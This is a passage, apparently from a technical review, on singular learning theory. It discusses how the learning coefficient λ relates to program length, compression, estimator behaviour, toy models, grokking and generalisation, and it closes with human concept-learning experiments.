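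The theorem guarantees that λ is low if a short program exists, but not the converse. The earlier bound on P(f) went in the opposite direction, guaranteeing that a frequent function is simple. The theorem's bound on λ can also be very loose. The obvious program for detecting an A uses all six rows, so the bound is 15, the same as for a regular model. But Clift and colleagues found a family of solutions with 14 free directions, which lowers the bound to ½(30 − 14) = 8. Some of this freedom exists because it doesn't matter what the machine writes on a square that it never reads again. Clift and colleagues conclude that λ is a more refined measure than program length, because it also depends on how the program uses each symbol and state.

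They estimated λ at between 3.2 and 8.1 for this task. For a second task, accepting strings with as many As as Bs, W has 240 dimensions and they estimated λ at between 3.9 and 4.4. A regular model with that many dimensions would have a λ of 120. They describe the estimates as rough, and the details are doubtful because one series for the first task fell from 8.1 to 3.2 when the maximum string length rose from 7 to 10. The exact λ can't fall when strings are added, because additional strings only give a program more ways to be wrong.

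### How a program's structure affects the loss

Murfet and Troiani study what happens near a correct program when the universal machine occasionally misreads an entry. For each possible misreading i, they define an influence function gᵢ(x), which counts the occasions on which making that misreading just once would turn the right answer to x into a wrong one. If the machine reads an entry five times while processing x, and a single misreading would make the answer wrong on two of those occasions, then gᵢ(x) = 2.

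Let H(w) be the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over the inputs. Near a correct program, K is within constant factors of H, so both have the same λ. Murfet and Troiani prove that the second derivatives of H at the program are

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 × the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs.

If two instructions never matter on the same input, this product is always zero. So when a program handles different kinds of input in separate branches, its matrix of second derivatives splits into separate blocks. The number of directions in which H curves quadratically equals the number of linearly independent influence functions. Higher derivatives depend in the same way on combinations of several misreadings.

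These results connect the program's structure to the shape of the loss, but a change in shape doesn't always change λ. Suppose two instructions have identical influence functions, and their misreading probabilities are ε₁ and ε₂. The probability of a wrong answer is then about ε₁ + ε₂, and H curves quadratically in only one direction. Since probabilities can't be negative, ε₁ and ε₂ can't cancel, so both must be small for H to be small. λ is therefore 1, the same as for two unrelated instructions. It would be 1/2 if they could cancel. λ is lower if the program can tolerate some misreadings with no effect on its answers.

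### A longer program with a lower λ

Suppose an instruction matters only once, and the universal machine misreads it with probability ε. The answer is then wrong with probability ε, so H = ε² and the instruction adds 1/2 to λ. Now suppose the program carries out the same instruction three times and takes a majority vote. The answer is wrong only if the machine misreads the instruction at least twice, which happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. H is then about 9ε⁴, so the instruction adds only 1/4. In general, if a program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of an instruction, but not after every combination of s + 1, the instruction adds 1/(2s + 2).

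Murfet and Troiani show that error correction of this kind makes many low-order terms of H vanish, which gives upper bounds on λ. It matters whether the program reuses one instruction or stores several copies of it. The table leaves out what the vote itself requires.

| Arrangement | Probability of a wrong answer | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| One entry, read once | ε | 1/2 |
| One entry, read three times, majority vote | about 3ε² | 1/4 |
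| Three separate entries, each read once, majority vote | about ε₁ε₂ + ε₁ε₃ + ε₂ε₃ | 3/4 |

Storing copies raises λ because each copy is a new set of numbers that has to be roughly right.

We can use this to compare two complete programs for the same task. The first contains 100 numbers that matter, each adding 1/2, so its λ is 50. The second runs the first program three times and takes a vote. The vote protects the original 100 numbers, so each adds only 1/4, but it requires 20 more numbers that are unprotected and add 1/2 each. The second program's λ is therefore 100/4 + 20/2 = 35, which is lower than the first's even though the program is longer. If we padded the first program with 20 more numbers that matter, the two would be equally long and the difference in λ would grow from 15 to 25.

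Both programs give the right answer to every input, so they fit any data set equally well. For large n, the posterior odds in favour of the longer program grow as n¹⁵. The longer program takes three times as many steps, but running time doesn't affect λ as long as the program finishes before the time limit. So even when every parameter is part of a program, the Bayesian learner does not always favour the shortest correct one.

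Murfet and Troiani warn that the smaller terms in the free energy may matter a great deal for programs. A wrong program with a low λ may also have lower free energy than every correct one until there are enough data. Clift and colleagues suggest that such solutions help explain why attempts to learn programs by gradient descent often get stuck. They propose changing the universal machine's language, for example by adding subroutines, because this would change the λ of each solution. Program length also depends on the language.

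The result on error correction may not apply to neural networks, because it relies on the universal machine drawing a fresh value each time it consults an entry. An error in a network's weight is the same every time the weight is used, so repeating a computation and taking a vote would repeat the error. A network could be robust to such errors in other ways, but we don't know whether training favours them.

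### A bound in bits

Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 Goodfire post, compares neural networks with Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian learning over all programs. Bushnaq counts the bits needed to locate a good predictor at a fixed tolerance, rather than measuring how volume shrinks in the limit.

He starts with a learner whose hypotheses are all programs of exactly T bits, with equal prior probability and limits on time and memory. Suppose a good predictor needs only ℓ bits. The remaining T − ℓ bits can take any values without affecting the output, so at least 2^(T−ℓ) programs behave identically, with a combined prior probability of at least 2^−ℓ. By the same argument that gave a total loss of −log₂ P(f) for exact labels, the learner's total loss exceeds this predictor's by at most ℓ bits. The uniform prior favours short programs because they leave more bits free, much as a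 simple function leaves more of a network's weights free.

For a network, choose any weight setting w* and a tolerance ε. Let W_ε be the set of weight settings whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε bits, for every possible input and label. With a uniform prior over a bounded region W, Bushnaq's bound is

learner's total loss ≤ total loss of w* + nε + log₂(volume of W / volume of W_ε).

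The last term is the number of bits needed to locate w* in weight space to the given tolerance. The proof has three steps:

1. The learner's total loss is −log₂ of the probability that the weight settings give to all n labels, averaged over the prior.
2. Leave out every weight setting outside W_ε. The average can only fall, so the loss we calculate can only rise.
3. Each setting in W_ε gives every label at least 2^−ε times the probability that w* gives it. Over n labels this costs at most nε bits, and the size of W_ε determines the remaining term.

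None of these steps depends on where the inputs come from. They could come from one distribution, from a different distribution every day, or from someone trying to confuse the learner, which is why Bushnaq presents the bound as a result about out-of-distribution generalisation. The bound also doesn't require n to be large or w* to be perfect, and we can choose whichever w* and ε give the lowest total.

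However, the bound applies to a learner that sees the right label after each prediction and updates on it. Suppose the learner sees outdoor photographs of animals and then indoor ones, and that locating a network that classifies both kinds well takes 5,000 bits. Learning to classify the outdoor photographs may use only a few of those bits. The learner could then make thousands of mistakes on the indoor ones, since a mistake on a two-class problem may use up as little as one bit. If we freeze the network before the switch, it can't learn from those mistakes, and the bound no longer limits their number.

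### How the volume differs from the one behind λ

The volume of W_ε resembles V(t), the volume whose shrinkage defines λ, but several details differ.

| | Volume behind λ | Volume in Bushnaq's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Average over the training distribution | Every possible input |
| Compared with | The truth | Any chosen predictor w* |
| Measure of error | Divergence | Largest difference in log-probability |
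| Tolerance | Shrinks as 1/n | Free choice |

The difference in inputs matters most for out-of-distribution behaviour. Suppose one unit is inactive on all outdoor photographs but active on some indoor ones. If the training distribution contains only outdoor photographs, the unit's weights can vary without affecting K, so they add nothing to λ. In Bushnaq's volume, the weights must also produce the right outputs on indoor photographs. He notes that we can shrink the set of possible inputs, for example by excluding images above a certain brightness, which may tighten the bound.

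The measure of error affects the exponent even in very simple models. Suppose a model assigns probability (1 + w)/2 to heads, and the coin is fair. The divergence is about w²/2, so it stays below t when |w| is below about √(2t), which gives λ = 1/2. The log-probabilities change by about |w| nats, so the change stays below t only when |w| is below about t, which gives an exponent of 1. With that exponent, the bound on excess loss is roughly log n, twice the learner's actual ½ log n, but it holds for every sequence of labels and not just on average.

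Goodfire leaves open whether the new volume, like V(t), usually follows a power law, and whether one could estimate the new volume's exponent for real networks. Bushnaq expects the exponent to be larger than λ, because a network that generalises to every input must also do well on the training distribution.

### Can a network stand in for a universal machine?

As with K(f), switching universal machines changes the bound for programs only by the length of a translator, if the new machine has enough time and memory. Bushnaq asks whether switching between programs and networks also changes the bound by only a fixed amount, and states two conjectures.

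Bushnaq's first conjecture is that a learner that uses programs does almost as well as one that uses a network. It does slightly worse only because it has to describe the architecture and approximate the weights with finite precision. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a universal machine with enough resources can simulate any network. The conjecture is also plausible because a larger W_ε takes fewer bits to locate, which is the same reason that frequent functions are simple.

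The second conjecture makes the opposite claim, that for every program, a network learner's total prediction loss exceeds the program's by at most roughly the program's length plus a fixed amount for building a universal machine out of weights. If so, networks would favour short programs almost as strongly as the program learner does. Bushnaq thinks the conjecture is false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials resemble random programs. The alternating labels discussed earlier support this doubt, because a very short program generates them but random polynomials almost never do.

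The conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory. Recurrent networks, which repeatedly update an internal state, can do this, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq at first thought this ability would be enough for the conjecture to hold, but he couldn't prove it for transformers.

The difficulty is with the weights that a short program doesn't need. Suppose we use one ReLU unit to store each bit of the program. A short program leaves many units spare, and for the proof to work, their weights should be as free as the unused bits of a program. We can switch off a spare unit by giving it a very negative bias, and its other weights can then vary a great deal. But the bias has to stay very negative, and the other weights can't become large enough to overcome it. If only half of a spare unit's settings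 were harmless, each spare unit would add one bit to the total, and 1,000 of them would add 1,000 bits even if the program had only 50. The constant in the bound for deep ReLU networks grows for a similar reason.

In Bushnaq's attempts, this problem multiplied the program-length term by a factor greater than 1. He had not tried recurrent networks when a commenter asked about them. He thinks a cleverer construction might succeed, or the architecture might need another property that nobody has identified.

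### Description length in the model's own language

λ has an exact relationship to description length if we let the model define the language. Suppose a sender wants to transmit n observations to a receiver, and both know the network's architecture. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a distribution and then uses it to encode the data. A more precise description takes more bits but shortens the encoded data. The redundancy Rₙ is how much longer the whole message is than it would need to be if both already knew the true distribution.

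Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code with

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent, that they have finitely many possible values, that the model can reproduce the true distribution, and that no probability in the model comes arbitrarily close to zero.

To build the code, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model is within some tolerance of one on the list. If the almost correct weights for a distribution take up a fraction v of W, its codeword has length −log v, so distributions that occupy more of weight space get shorter codewords. The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, because n observations can't justify finer distinctions. The volume law then gives the two main terms of Rₙ.

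This has the same form as the free energy formula, but here λ measures the length of a message. The message is short only because the sender and receiver already share the model. For (1 + θ³)g(x), they share the whole table g, so the sender doesn't have to transmit it, however long it is. By the theorem, λ is therefore a description length in the network's language. Whether λ also tracks program length depends on how much length is added by translating between this language and a programming language, which is the question behind Bushnaq's conjectures.

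### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues also give a less formal argument about rounding weights. If we store each of d weights with b bits, the rounding cells get smaller as b grows. Setting the volume of a cell equal to the volume of weights whose loss rises by at most ε gives, as the leading term,

b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

This treats a cell as acceptable if its volume is small enough, but the cell also has to fit inside the region. Take K = w₁² with a second weight that has no effect, so λ = 1/2 and d = 2, and set the loss tolerance ε to 1/256. The formula gives 2 bits per weight. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, two bits mean a spacing of 1/2, so rounding can change w₁ by up to 1/4 and raise the loss to 1/16, which is 16 times the tolerance. Staying within the tolerance requires 4 bits for w₁ and none for the other weight. Rounding every weight equally uses bits on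 the weight that has no effect, so the relationship between λ and rounding has to be tested by experiment.

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues divided a range from −m to m into equal intervals and rounded every weight to the nearest allowed value, choosing m to minimize the loss. They measured how compressible the model was by the smallest number of intervals that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5. The loss began to rise steeply at around this tolerance, and other tolerances gave similar results.

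Checkpoints with a higher estimated local λ needed more intervals. The relationship was close to linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98), although the fits left out some checkpoints. Compressing the weight matrices by factorisation also tended to work less well when λ was higher.

This is good evidence that the estimates of λ measure a real property of large models, for which nobody knows the true λ, but it is weaker evidence for the formula. At a tolerance of 0.5, the leading term is only λ/d, or at most half a bit per weight, although this rounding method needs at least three allowed values. The main plot shows the number of intervals, but the formula predicts a straight line for its logarithm, the number of bits. Over a narrow range, it is hard to tell which of the two follows a straight line. Finally, both quantities rose during training, so anything else that grows steadily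 during training would correlate with them too.

The rounded weights and the code that runs the network together form a program that computes nearly the same function as the network. If the network is highly compressible, this program is short, but a network that resists compression may also compute a function with a short program. For example, a network that had memorised the output of a pseudorandom number generator might need many bits per weight, although the generator takes only a few lines of code.

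## What do measurements on trained networks show?

The compression experiments relied on estimates of the local λ, because nobody can calculate it for a language model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the estimator they used, which most other experiments on singular learning theory also use.

### Estimating λ by perturbing the weights

The estimator measures how much the loss rises when the weights wander around a trained solution w*. It has four steps:

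1. Start at w*.
2. Make a small move that combines a gradient step on a random batch of examples, a pull back towards w* and some random noise.
3. Repeat this many times, discard the early moves and average the training loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ, where β = 1/log n.

In symbols, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)).

In the long run, the moves approximately sample weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²). This is a Bayesian posterior, except that β weakens the influence of the data and γ sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards w*.

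The volume law explains why this gives λ. If the volume of weights with excess loss below t grows as t^λ, the volume with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Sampling multiplies this by e^(−nβt), so the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For K = w², for example, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. With n = 50,000, nβ is about 4,620, so an average excess loss of 0.1 nats gives an estimate of about 462.

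This calculation works for any β, but Watanabe had shown that with β = 1/log n the average of nLₙ matches the free energy in its leading terms. A small β also makes the sampler visit weights with a higher loss, where chance variation in the training sample matters less.

Each move takes about as much computation as a step of SGD, so the method works for large networks. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact λ. The estimates were accurate at perfect solutions and at solutions found by SGD. The test is demanding because these networks are highly degenerate as well as large. Many different sets of weight matrices have the same product, so λ can be far below half the number of weights. For ordinary image and language networks, the true λ is unknown, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates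 only between similar models.

The estimate also depends on the settings, especially γ, whose effect we can calculate exactly for a single weight. The table uses n = 50,000 and two basins whose true λ is 1/2.

| Basin | Estimate with γ = 1 | Estimate with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| K = w² | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| K = w²/10,000 | 0.24 | 0.005 |

A strong pull towards w* therefore hides directions in which the loss rises slowly. If the pull is too weak, the sampler may leave the solution. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the size of the neighbourhood has to be chosen, and that the λ of a neighbourhood is the smallest local λ in it. If the sampler strays, the estimate can therefore reflect the λ of a more degenerate solution nearby. The sampler may also find weights with a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. The estimate also depends on the step size, the number of steps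 and how many are discarded.

Muta and Imaizumi, from outside the group that developed the estimator, compared its estimates of λ with their theorem that the loss curves quadratically in at most 2λ directions. They set up small networks to compute the zero function and took 2,500 sampling steps around each solution, discarding the first 750. In networks with GELU units, the number of strongly curved directions was roughly at most twice the estimate, with some fluctuations. In ReLU networks, to which the theorem does not apply, the results did not clearly support this limit. Weakly curved directions complicate the comparison because they count fully in the theorem but may add almost nothing to the estimate.

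### Polygons in a toy model

The best test of the free energy formula uses a network small enough for an exact calculation of λ. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a model that Elhage and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. "Superposition" means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to store them in. Here the input consists of six numbers, only one of which is non-zero. The network compresses them to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

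f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The network has 18 parameters, 12 in W and 6 in b. Each column of W shows how the network stores one feature, and we can draw it as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss is zero when the tips of the arrows form certain regular polygons. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow has zero length and the network ignores the sixth feature. The "pentagon plus" has the same arrows but a positive bias for the ignored feature, so the network outputs a constant guess for that feature.

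| Solution | Local λ | Loss (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon plus | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

We can check these values of λ by counting the parameter directions that change the function and dividing by two. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the function, so at most 17 directions count, which gives 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary a little without any effect, which removes three more directions and lowers λ by 1.5.

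The free energy formula then predicts which solution dominates the posterior. In the probability model that Chen and colleagues use, the hexagon's smaller error lowers its free energy by about 0.0103 nats per example relative to the pentagon, while the pentagon's lower λ gives it an advantage of 1.5 log n nats. With 100 examples, the pentagon's advantage is larger, at 6.9 nats against 1.0. With 5,000 examples, the hexagon's is larger, at 51 nats against 13. The two balance at about 1,000 examples if we ignore the bounded terms, which can shift the crossing considerably. The pentagon plus has the same λ as the hexagon and a larger error, so it should not dominate once n is large.

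When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different values of n, the main transition the formula predicted occurred. This is good evidence that the formula can predict which internal structure a Bayesian learner prefers, even when n is far from the large-n limit. But the model has only 18 parameters, and the hexagon is barely degenerate, with a λ of 8.5 compared with 9 for a regular model of the same size.

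Chen and colleagues also trained the model with SGD. The loss repeatedly plateaued and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ jumped up with each drop. They call these curves "opposing staircases". They propose that a transition in the posterior underlies each sudden change in training, although the posterior changes with the number of examples rather than over training steps. Hoogland acknowledges the gap in this kind of argument and describes the strategy as modelling SGD as an idealised Bayesian learner, then checking whether the predictions hold for real training.

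The staircases fit this proposal but don't establish it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on deep linear networks, where gradient descent also moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. That work explains the pattern by following gradient descent past a series of saddle points, without using a posterior. This half of the study is therefore evidence only about training dynamics.

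The test loss fell together with the training loss while λ rose, so a lower λ does not always go with better generalisation. We can expect a lower λ to help only among solutions that are about equally accurate.

### Stages and circuits in a small transformer

The small language model that trained in four or five stages is a transformer with two layers and eight attention heads per layer. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of texts. Lau and colleagues say this work used the estimated λ to detect transitions as the model acquired in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. The stages are evidence about training dynamics, and only their timing is evidence about internal structure. If λ changes while a new ability appears, the change in degeneracy could be a cause, a consequence or a side effect.

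Experiments that intervene in training can give stronger evidence. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the training data to change which structures formed in the same kind of transformer. To measure how each training example affects each attention head, they first let the head's weights vary near their trained values, much as in the estimator, and recorded whether the loss on that example tended to rise and fall with the overall loss. They call this covariance a susceptibility. It predicts, without retraining the model, how the head's freedom to vary would change if the example counted slightly more in training.

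If χ is the table of all these susceptibilities and dh is a small change in the weighting of the data, the predicted change in the model's structure is χ·dh. Wang and Murfet invert this relationship by choosing a structural change and calculating the smallest reweighting of the data that should produce it.

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" has already appeared in a text, the circuit helps predict "cat" after a later "the". One pattern in the table of susceptibilities linked this circuit to repeated phrases in the data. They multiplied the importance of the relevant tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models for each value.

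The circuit almost never formed with a factor of 0. It formed earlier with factors of 2 and 4 than in the unmodified runs. Models trained with a factor of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a factor of 4 often had three.

This experiment tests internal structure, and the prediction was correct. The result is not very surprising, because we would expect a model to learn less about repeated phrases if training ignores them. It shows that the susceptibilities pick out relevant data, but it doesn't test whether λ governs what a network learns.

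### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment in *Patterning* comes closer to the question of generalisation. Wang and Murfet used a task from earlier work by Li and colleagues, in which a transformer has to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit the training data perfectly:

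- Nested accepts only correctly nested sequences.
- Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing parentheses.

The omitted sequences show which rule a network has learned. A network that uses Nested rejects them all and scores close to 1, while one that uses Equal-Count accepts them and scores close to 0. In the original training runs, most networks learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested.

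Both rules fit equally well, so by the free energy formula the Bayesian learner should prefer the one with the lower λ, at least when n is large. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find examples that should raise λ for one rule more than for the other, then generated similar examples and added them to the training data. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have an extra pair of either opening or closing parentheses, and for most of their length the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. Both rules reject all these sequences, so the new examples don't directly favour either rule.

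For each version of the data, they trained 100 new networks.

| Training data | Effect on the estimated λ | Mean score on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" sequences | Rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" sequences | Falls for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" sequences worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" sequences were supposed to raise λ for Equal-Count but instead lowered it for Nested, which still shifted the difference in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a method that assumes tiny ones.

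This is the most direct evidence so far that λ is related to which of two perfect solutions training finds, and the two solutions generalise differently. But only two changes to the data were tested, and the method wrongly predicted how one of them would change λ. There may also be a simpler explanation. Sequences that are almost nested but have too many closing parentheses make careful counting more useful, so they might encourage Equal-Count however λ changes.

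The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the formula. If we treat the mean score as the share of networks that learned Nested, the "almost equal" sequences raised the odds of Nested from 0.45 to 0.99, a log-odds shift of 0.8 nats. In the formula, changing the difference in λ by 1 shifts the log-odds by log n, or 10.8 nats with 50,000 examples. A Bayesian learner should therefore nearly always choose the same rule, unless the two free energies are almost equal. Wang and Murfet explicitly assume that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. Their experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect but doesn't test its predicted size.

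### Grokking

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, proposes that grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising, is a move from a solution with high λ to one with lower λ. The task is addition modulo a prime p. The network has no biases and one hidden layer of H units, each of which squares its input.

Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for both kinds of solution:

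- For a memorising solution, in which only the output weights have adapted to the data, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pH/2.
- For a generalising solution, in which all the weights have adapted, λ = H(3p − 1)/2.

Their main experiment uses p = 53 and H = 1,024. With these values, the first formula gives a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the second gives 80,896. The formulas therefore give the generalising solution the higher λ, but the proposal requires it to have the lower one. This doesn't refute the proposal, because the formulas describe different models. The first treats the incoming weights as frozen and leaves them out, while the second counts every weight.

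The second formula also assumes almost no degeneracy. The network has 162,816 weights, and each of its 1,024 units can be rescaled without changing the function. The formula subtracts the 1,024 rescalings from the number of weights, which leaves 161,792, and halves the result to get 80,896. It can't be exact for this data set either. There are only 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each, so the function consists of 148,877 numbers, but the formula counts 161,792 independent ways to change it. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a reference value for typical solutions and say that a trained network may have a lower λ, for example if it effectively uses fewer units.

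The case for the proposal therefore rests on the measured curves, which average 100 training runs. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on new examples climbed sharply. The λ estimates used only the training data, yet they gave information about generalisation that training accuracy did not. Panickssery and Vaintrob had reported similar curves in 2023.

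Cullen and colleagues also tracked a simpler measure, the total curvature of the loss. It rose and fell closely with λ until the end of the transition from memorising to generalising. After that, λ kept falling towards a plateau while the curvature increased. So λ was no more informative than ordinary curvature about the transition itself.

The experiment finds that a lower λ is associated with better generalisation over the course of a training run. It does not show that the lower λ caused the improvement, since weight decay and continued training may have changed both.

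### Does a lower λ go with a lower test error?

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and changed one setting of SGD at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all raised test accuracy and lowered the estimated λ, even though most runs reached a training loss of about zero. Penalising large weights also lowered the estimated λ. They describe the pattern as consistent and show it in curves, but they don't report a correlation coefficient, so we can't tell how much of the variation in test error λ explains.

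The theory predicts this pattern for solutions that fit the training data equally well. But each comparison changes a setting that might affect λ and test accuracy separately. A more informative test would use a case where changing the setting has the opposite of its usual effect on accuracy. Mingard and colleagues found such a case when they used squared error as the loss, because larger batches then improved generalisation. If λ also fell with larger batches there, the link between λ and accuracy would be more convincing.

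In the grokking study, the final λ grew in proportion to network width, yet networks of every width eventually generalised. A higher λ in a wider network therefore did not mean that it had failed to learn the rule. The λ/n theorem compares solutions for a Bayesian learner with large n, and is no reason to expect λ estimates from different architectures to rank trained networks correctly.

Muta and Imaizumi try to provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on Bayesian learning. Suppose that w₀ reproduces the truth perfectly and that training ends at weights w within a small distance δ of w₀. Under their assumptions, which include an analytic loss, the following holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/2B²):

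true loss ≤ training loss + 96·√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η.

Here λ is the local value at w₀, B is an upper limit on the loss near w₀, and L and C are constants that depend on how the loss responds to the weights. We can choose any positive η. The bound is lower near solutions with a lower λ, and it applies however the learner found w.

The bound is too loose to explain the performance of real networks. With λ = 1,000, n = 50,000 and L = B = 1, the square-root term alone is 19.2, although the loss can't exceed 1 in this example. The term falls below 1 only with more than 18 million examples. The condition on w also assumes much of what we want to explain, because weights close enough to a perfect solution have a low true loss anyway.

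λ also plays a limited role in the proof. Muta and Imaizumi first derive a bound from r, the number of directions in which the loss curves quadratically, and then replace r with 2λ, which is at least as large. The bound with r is therefore always at least as good, and the guarantee gains nothing from the subtler kinds of degeneracy that affect λ but not r.

Their own example shows why λ at particular weights can't determine the test error. In a linear network with two matrices, they compare solutions with local λs of 7 and 10.5 that compute exactly the same function, and so have the same error on every possible test set. The difference in λ reflects the functions that nearby weights compute, and so how easily a learner can settle close to the right function.

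### Is there enough data for the formulas?

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that they apply to real networks at realistic values of n, the number of training examples. The theorems fix the number of weights and let n grow. Real networks have so many weights that, in the worst case, the formulas might become accurate only when n is exponentially large in some power of the number of weights. Vaintrob admits that worst cases often don't occur in practice, so he gives two examples.

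The first is modular addition, the task from the grokking study. Vaintrob cites a calculation from mean-field theory, a method from physics for systems with many similar parts. According to this calculation, each hidden unit behaves roughly as if training had drawn its weights at random from a common distribution. The units' errors average out, so the network's answers are approximately right. The free energy depends mainly on the number of units and the shape of this distribution. No single degenerate solution dominates, so a local analysis around one solution would miss the main effect.

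The grokking formula illustrates the difficulty. For the estimator to give the formula's λ of 80,896, the sampled networks would need an average loss of about 229, even with all 2,809 examples in the training set. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of about 0.5. Even if the formula's λ were right in the limit, the estimator could measure it with this amount of data only by sampling networks with far higher loss than any useful network.

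Vaintrob's second example is a two-matrix linear network that has to reproduce a given matrix. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each independent direction. λ falls below the regular value when some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. Vaintrob says that most singular values in real networks' weight matrices instead shrink gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

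Suppose α is 0.4, the matrix has 1,000 singular values, and we treat all but the first 100 as zero. The 100th and 101st are both about 0.158, so there is no gap between them to justify the cut-off. The 900 discarded values account for about 47 per cent of the matrix's total squared size. Vaintrob reports that no choice of cut-off gives even roughly the right free energy over a range of n, although he leaves out much of the mathematics.

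This is a serious objection to Pepin Lehalleur's suggestion that one can often use a nearby singular model when the exact model is not degenerate, but it doesn't undermine the measurements. Vaintrob values the work on susceptibilities and on λ̂, but thinks they measure general thermodynamic quantities, which would be informative even without a singularity. On this view, λ̂ is a kind of heat capacity, since it measures how the average loss responds to the sampler's noise.

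Experiments at modest n partly address Vaintrob's concern. In the polygon model, the formula correctly predicted a transition in the posterior, and by the rough calculation above, about 1,000 examples should be enough for it. The estimator also recovered the known λ of linear networks with 100 million parameters, so a large number of weights does not by itself prevent accurate estimates. But the polygon model has only 18 parameters, and the linear networks have exact degeneracies by design, so neither experiment tests the case Vaintrob has in mind, in which a very large number of weights is combined with degeneracies that are only approximate.

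One can test for this case by repeating the estimate with different values of nβ. If the volume law holds at the relevant tolerances, λ̂ stays the same, apart from a slow drift when m is greater than 1. For K = w⁴ + 0.01w², the estimate moves from about 1/4 to 1/2 as nβ grows. Vaintrob says that in the networks he cares about, λ̂ does not stabilize as the theory predicts. If he is right, an estimate describes the loss at the scale the experimenter chose, and one can't use it as λ in λ/n to predict the test error.

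## Do networks and people prefer the same solutions?

Psychologists have long studied which rules people learn easily, mostly by asking them to sort artificial objects into categories. We can compare their results with a network's function prior. But a network trained on texts that people wrote, or on photographs that people took and labelled, may have picked up human preferences from its data. To find out whether networks and people agree before training, we need networks that have learned nothing from human-made data.

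### What people find easy to learn

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) asked 215 people to learn invented species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in three or four two-valued features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. For each species, a computer showed every possible amoeba at once, with members in the upper half of the screen and non-members in the lower half. After 10 to 20 seconds, the screen changed and people classified the same amoebas one at a time. The experiment covered 41 logically distinct types of species.

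Feldman measured a species' complexity by the number of times features are mentioned in its shortest formula using AND, OR and NOT. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variance in performance, and Feldman acknowledges that something else must explain the rest.

Six of the 41 types had been well known since 1961. In each, the objects have three features, written here as bits a, b and c, and four of the eight objects belong to the species.

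| Type | Which objects belong | Feldman's formula length | Shortest length | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is 0 | 1 | 1 | Easiest |
| II | a equals b | 4 | 4 | Second |
| III | b is 0 if c is 1, otherwise a is 0 | 6 | 4 | Middle |
| IV | At most one bit is 1 | 6 | 5 | Middle |
| V | a is 0, but 1 if b and c are both 1 | 6 | 6 | Middle |
| VI | The number of ones is even | 10 | 10 | Hardest |

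Feldman wrote that formula length predicts this order precisely. However, he used rules of thumb to find short formulas, and two of his formulas can be shortened. Type III can be written as "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)", which mentions features only four times. It is therefore only as complex as type II, although people find it harder. Copying one bit is still easiest, and the parity of three bits, which is type VI up to a swap of the labels, is still hardest.

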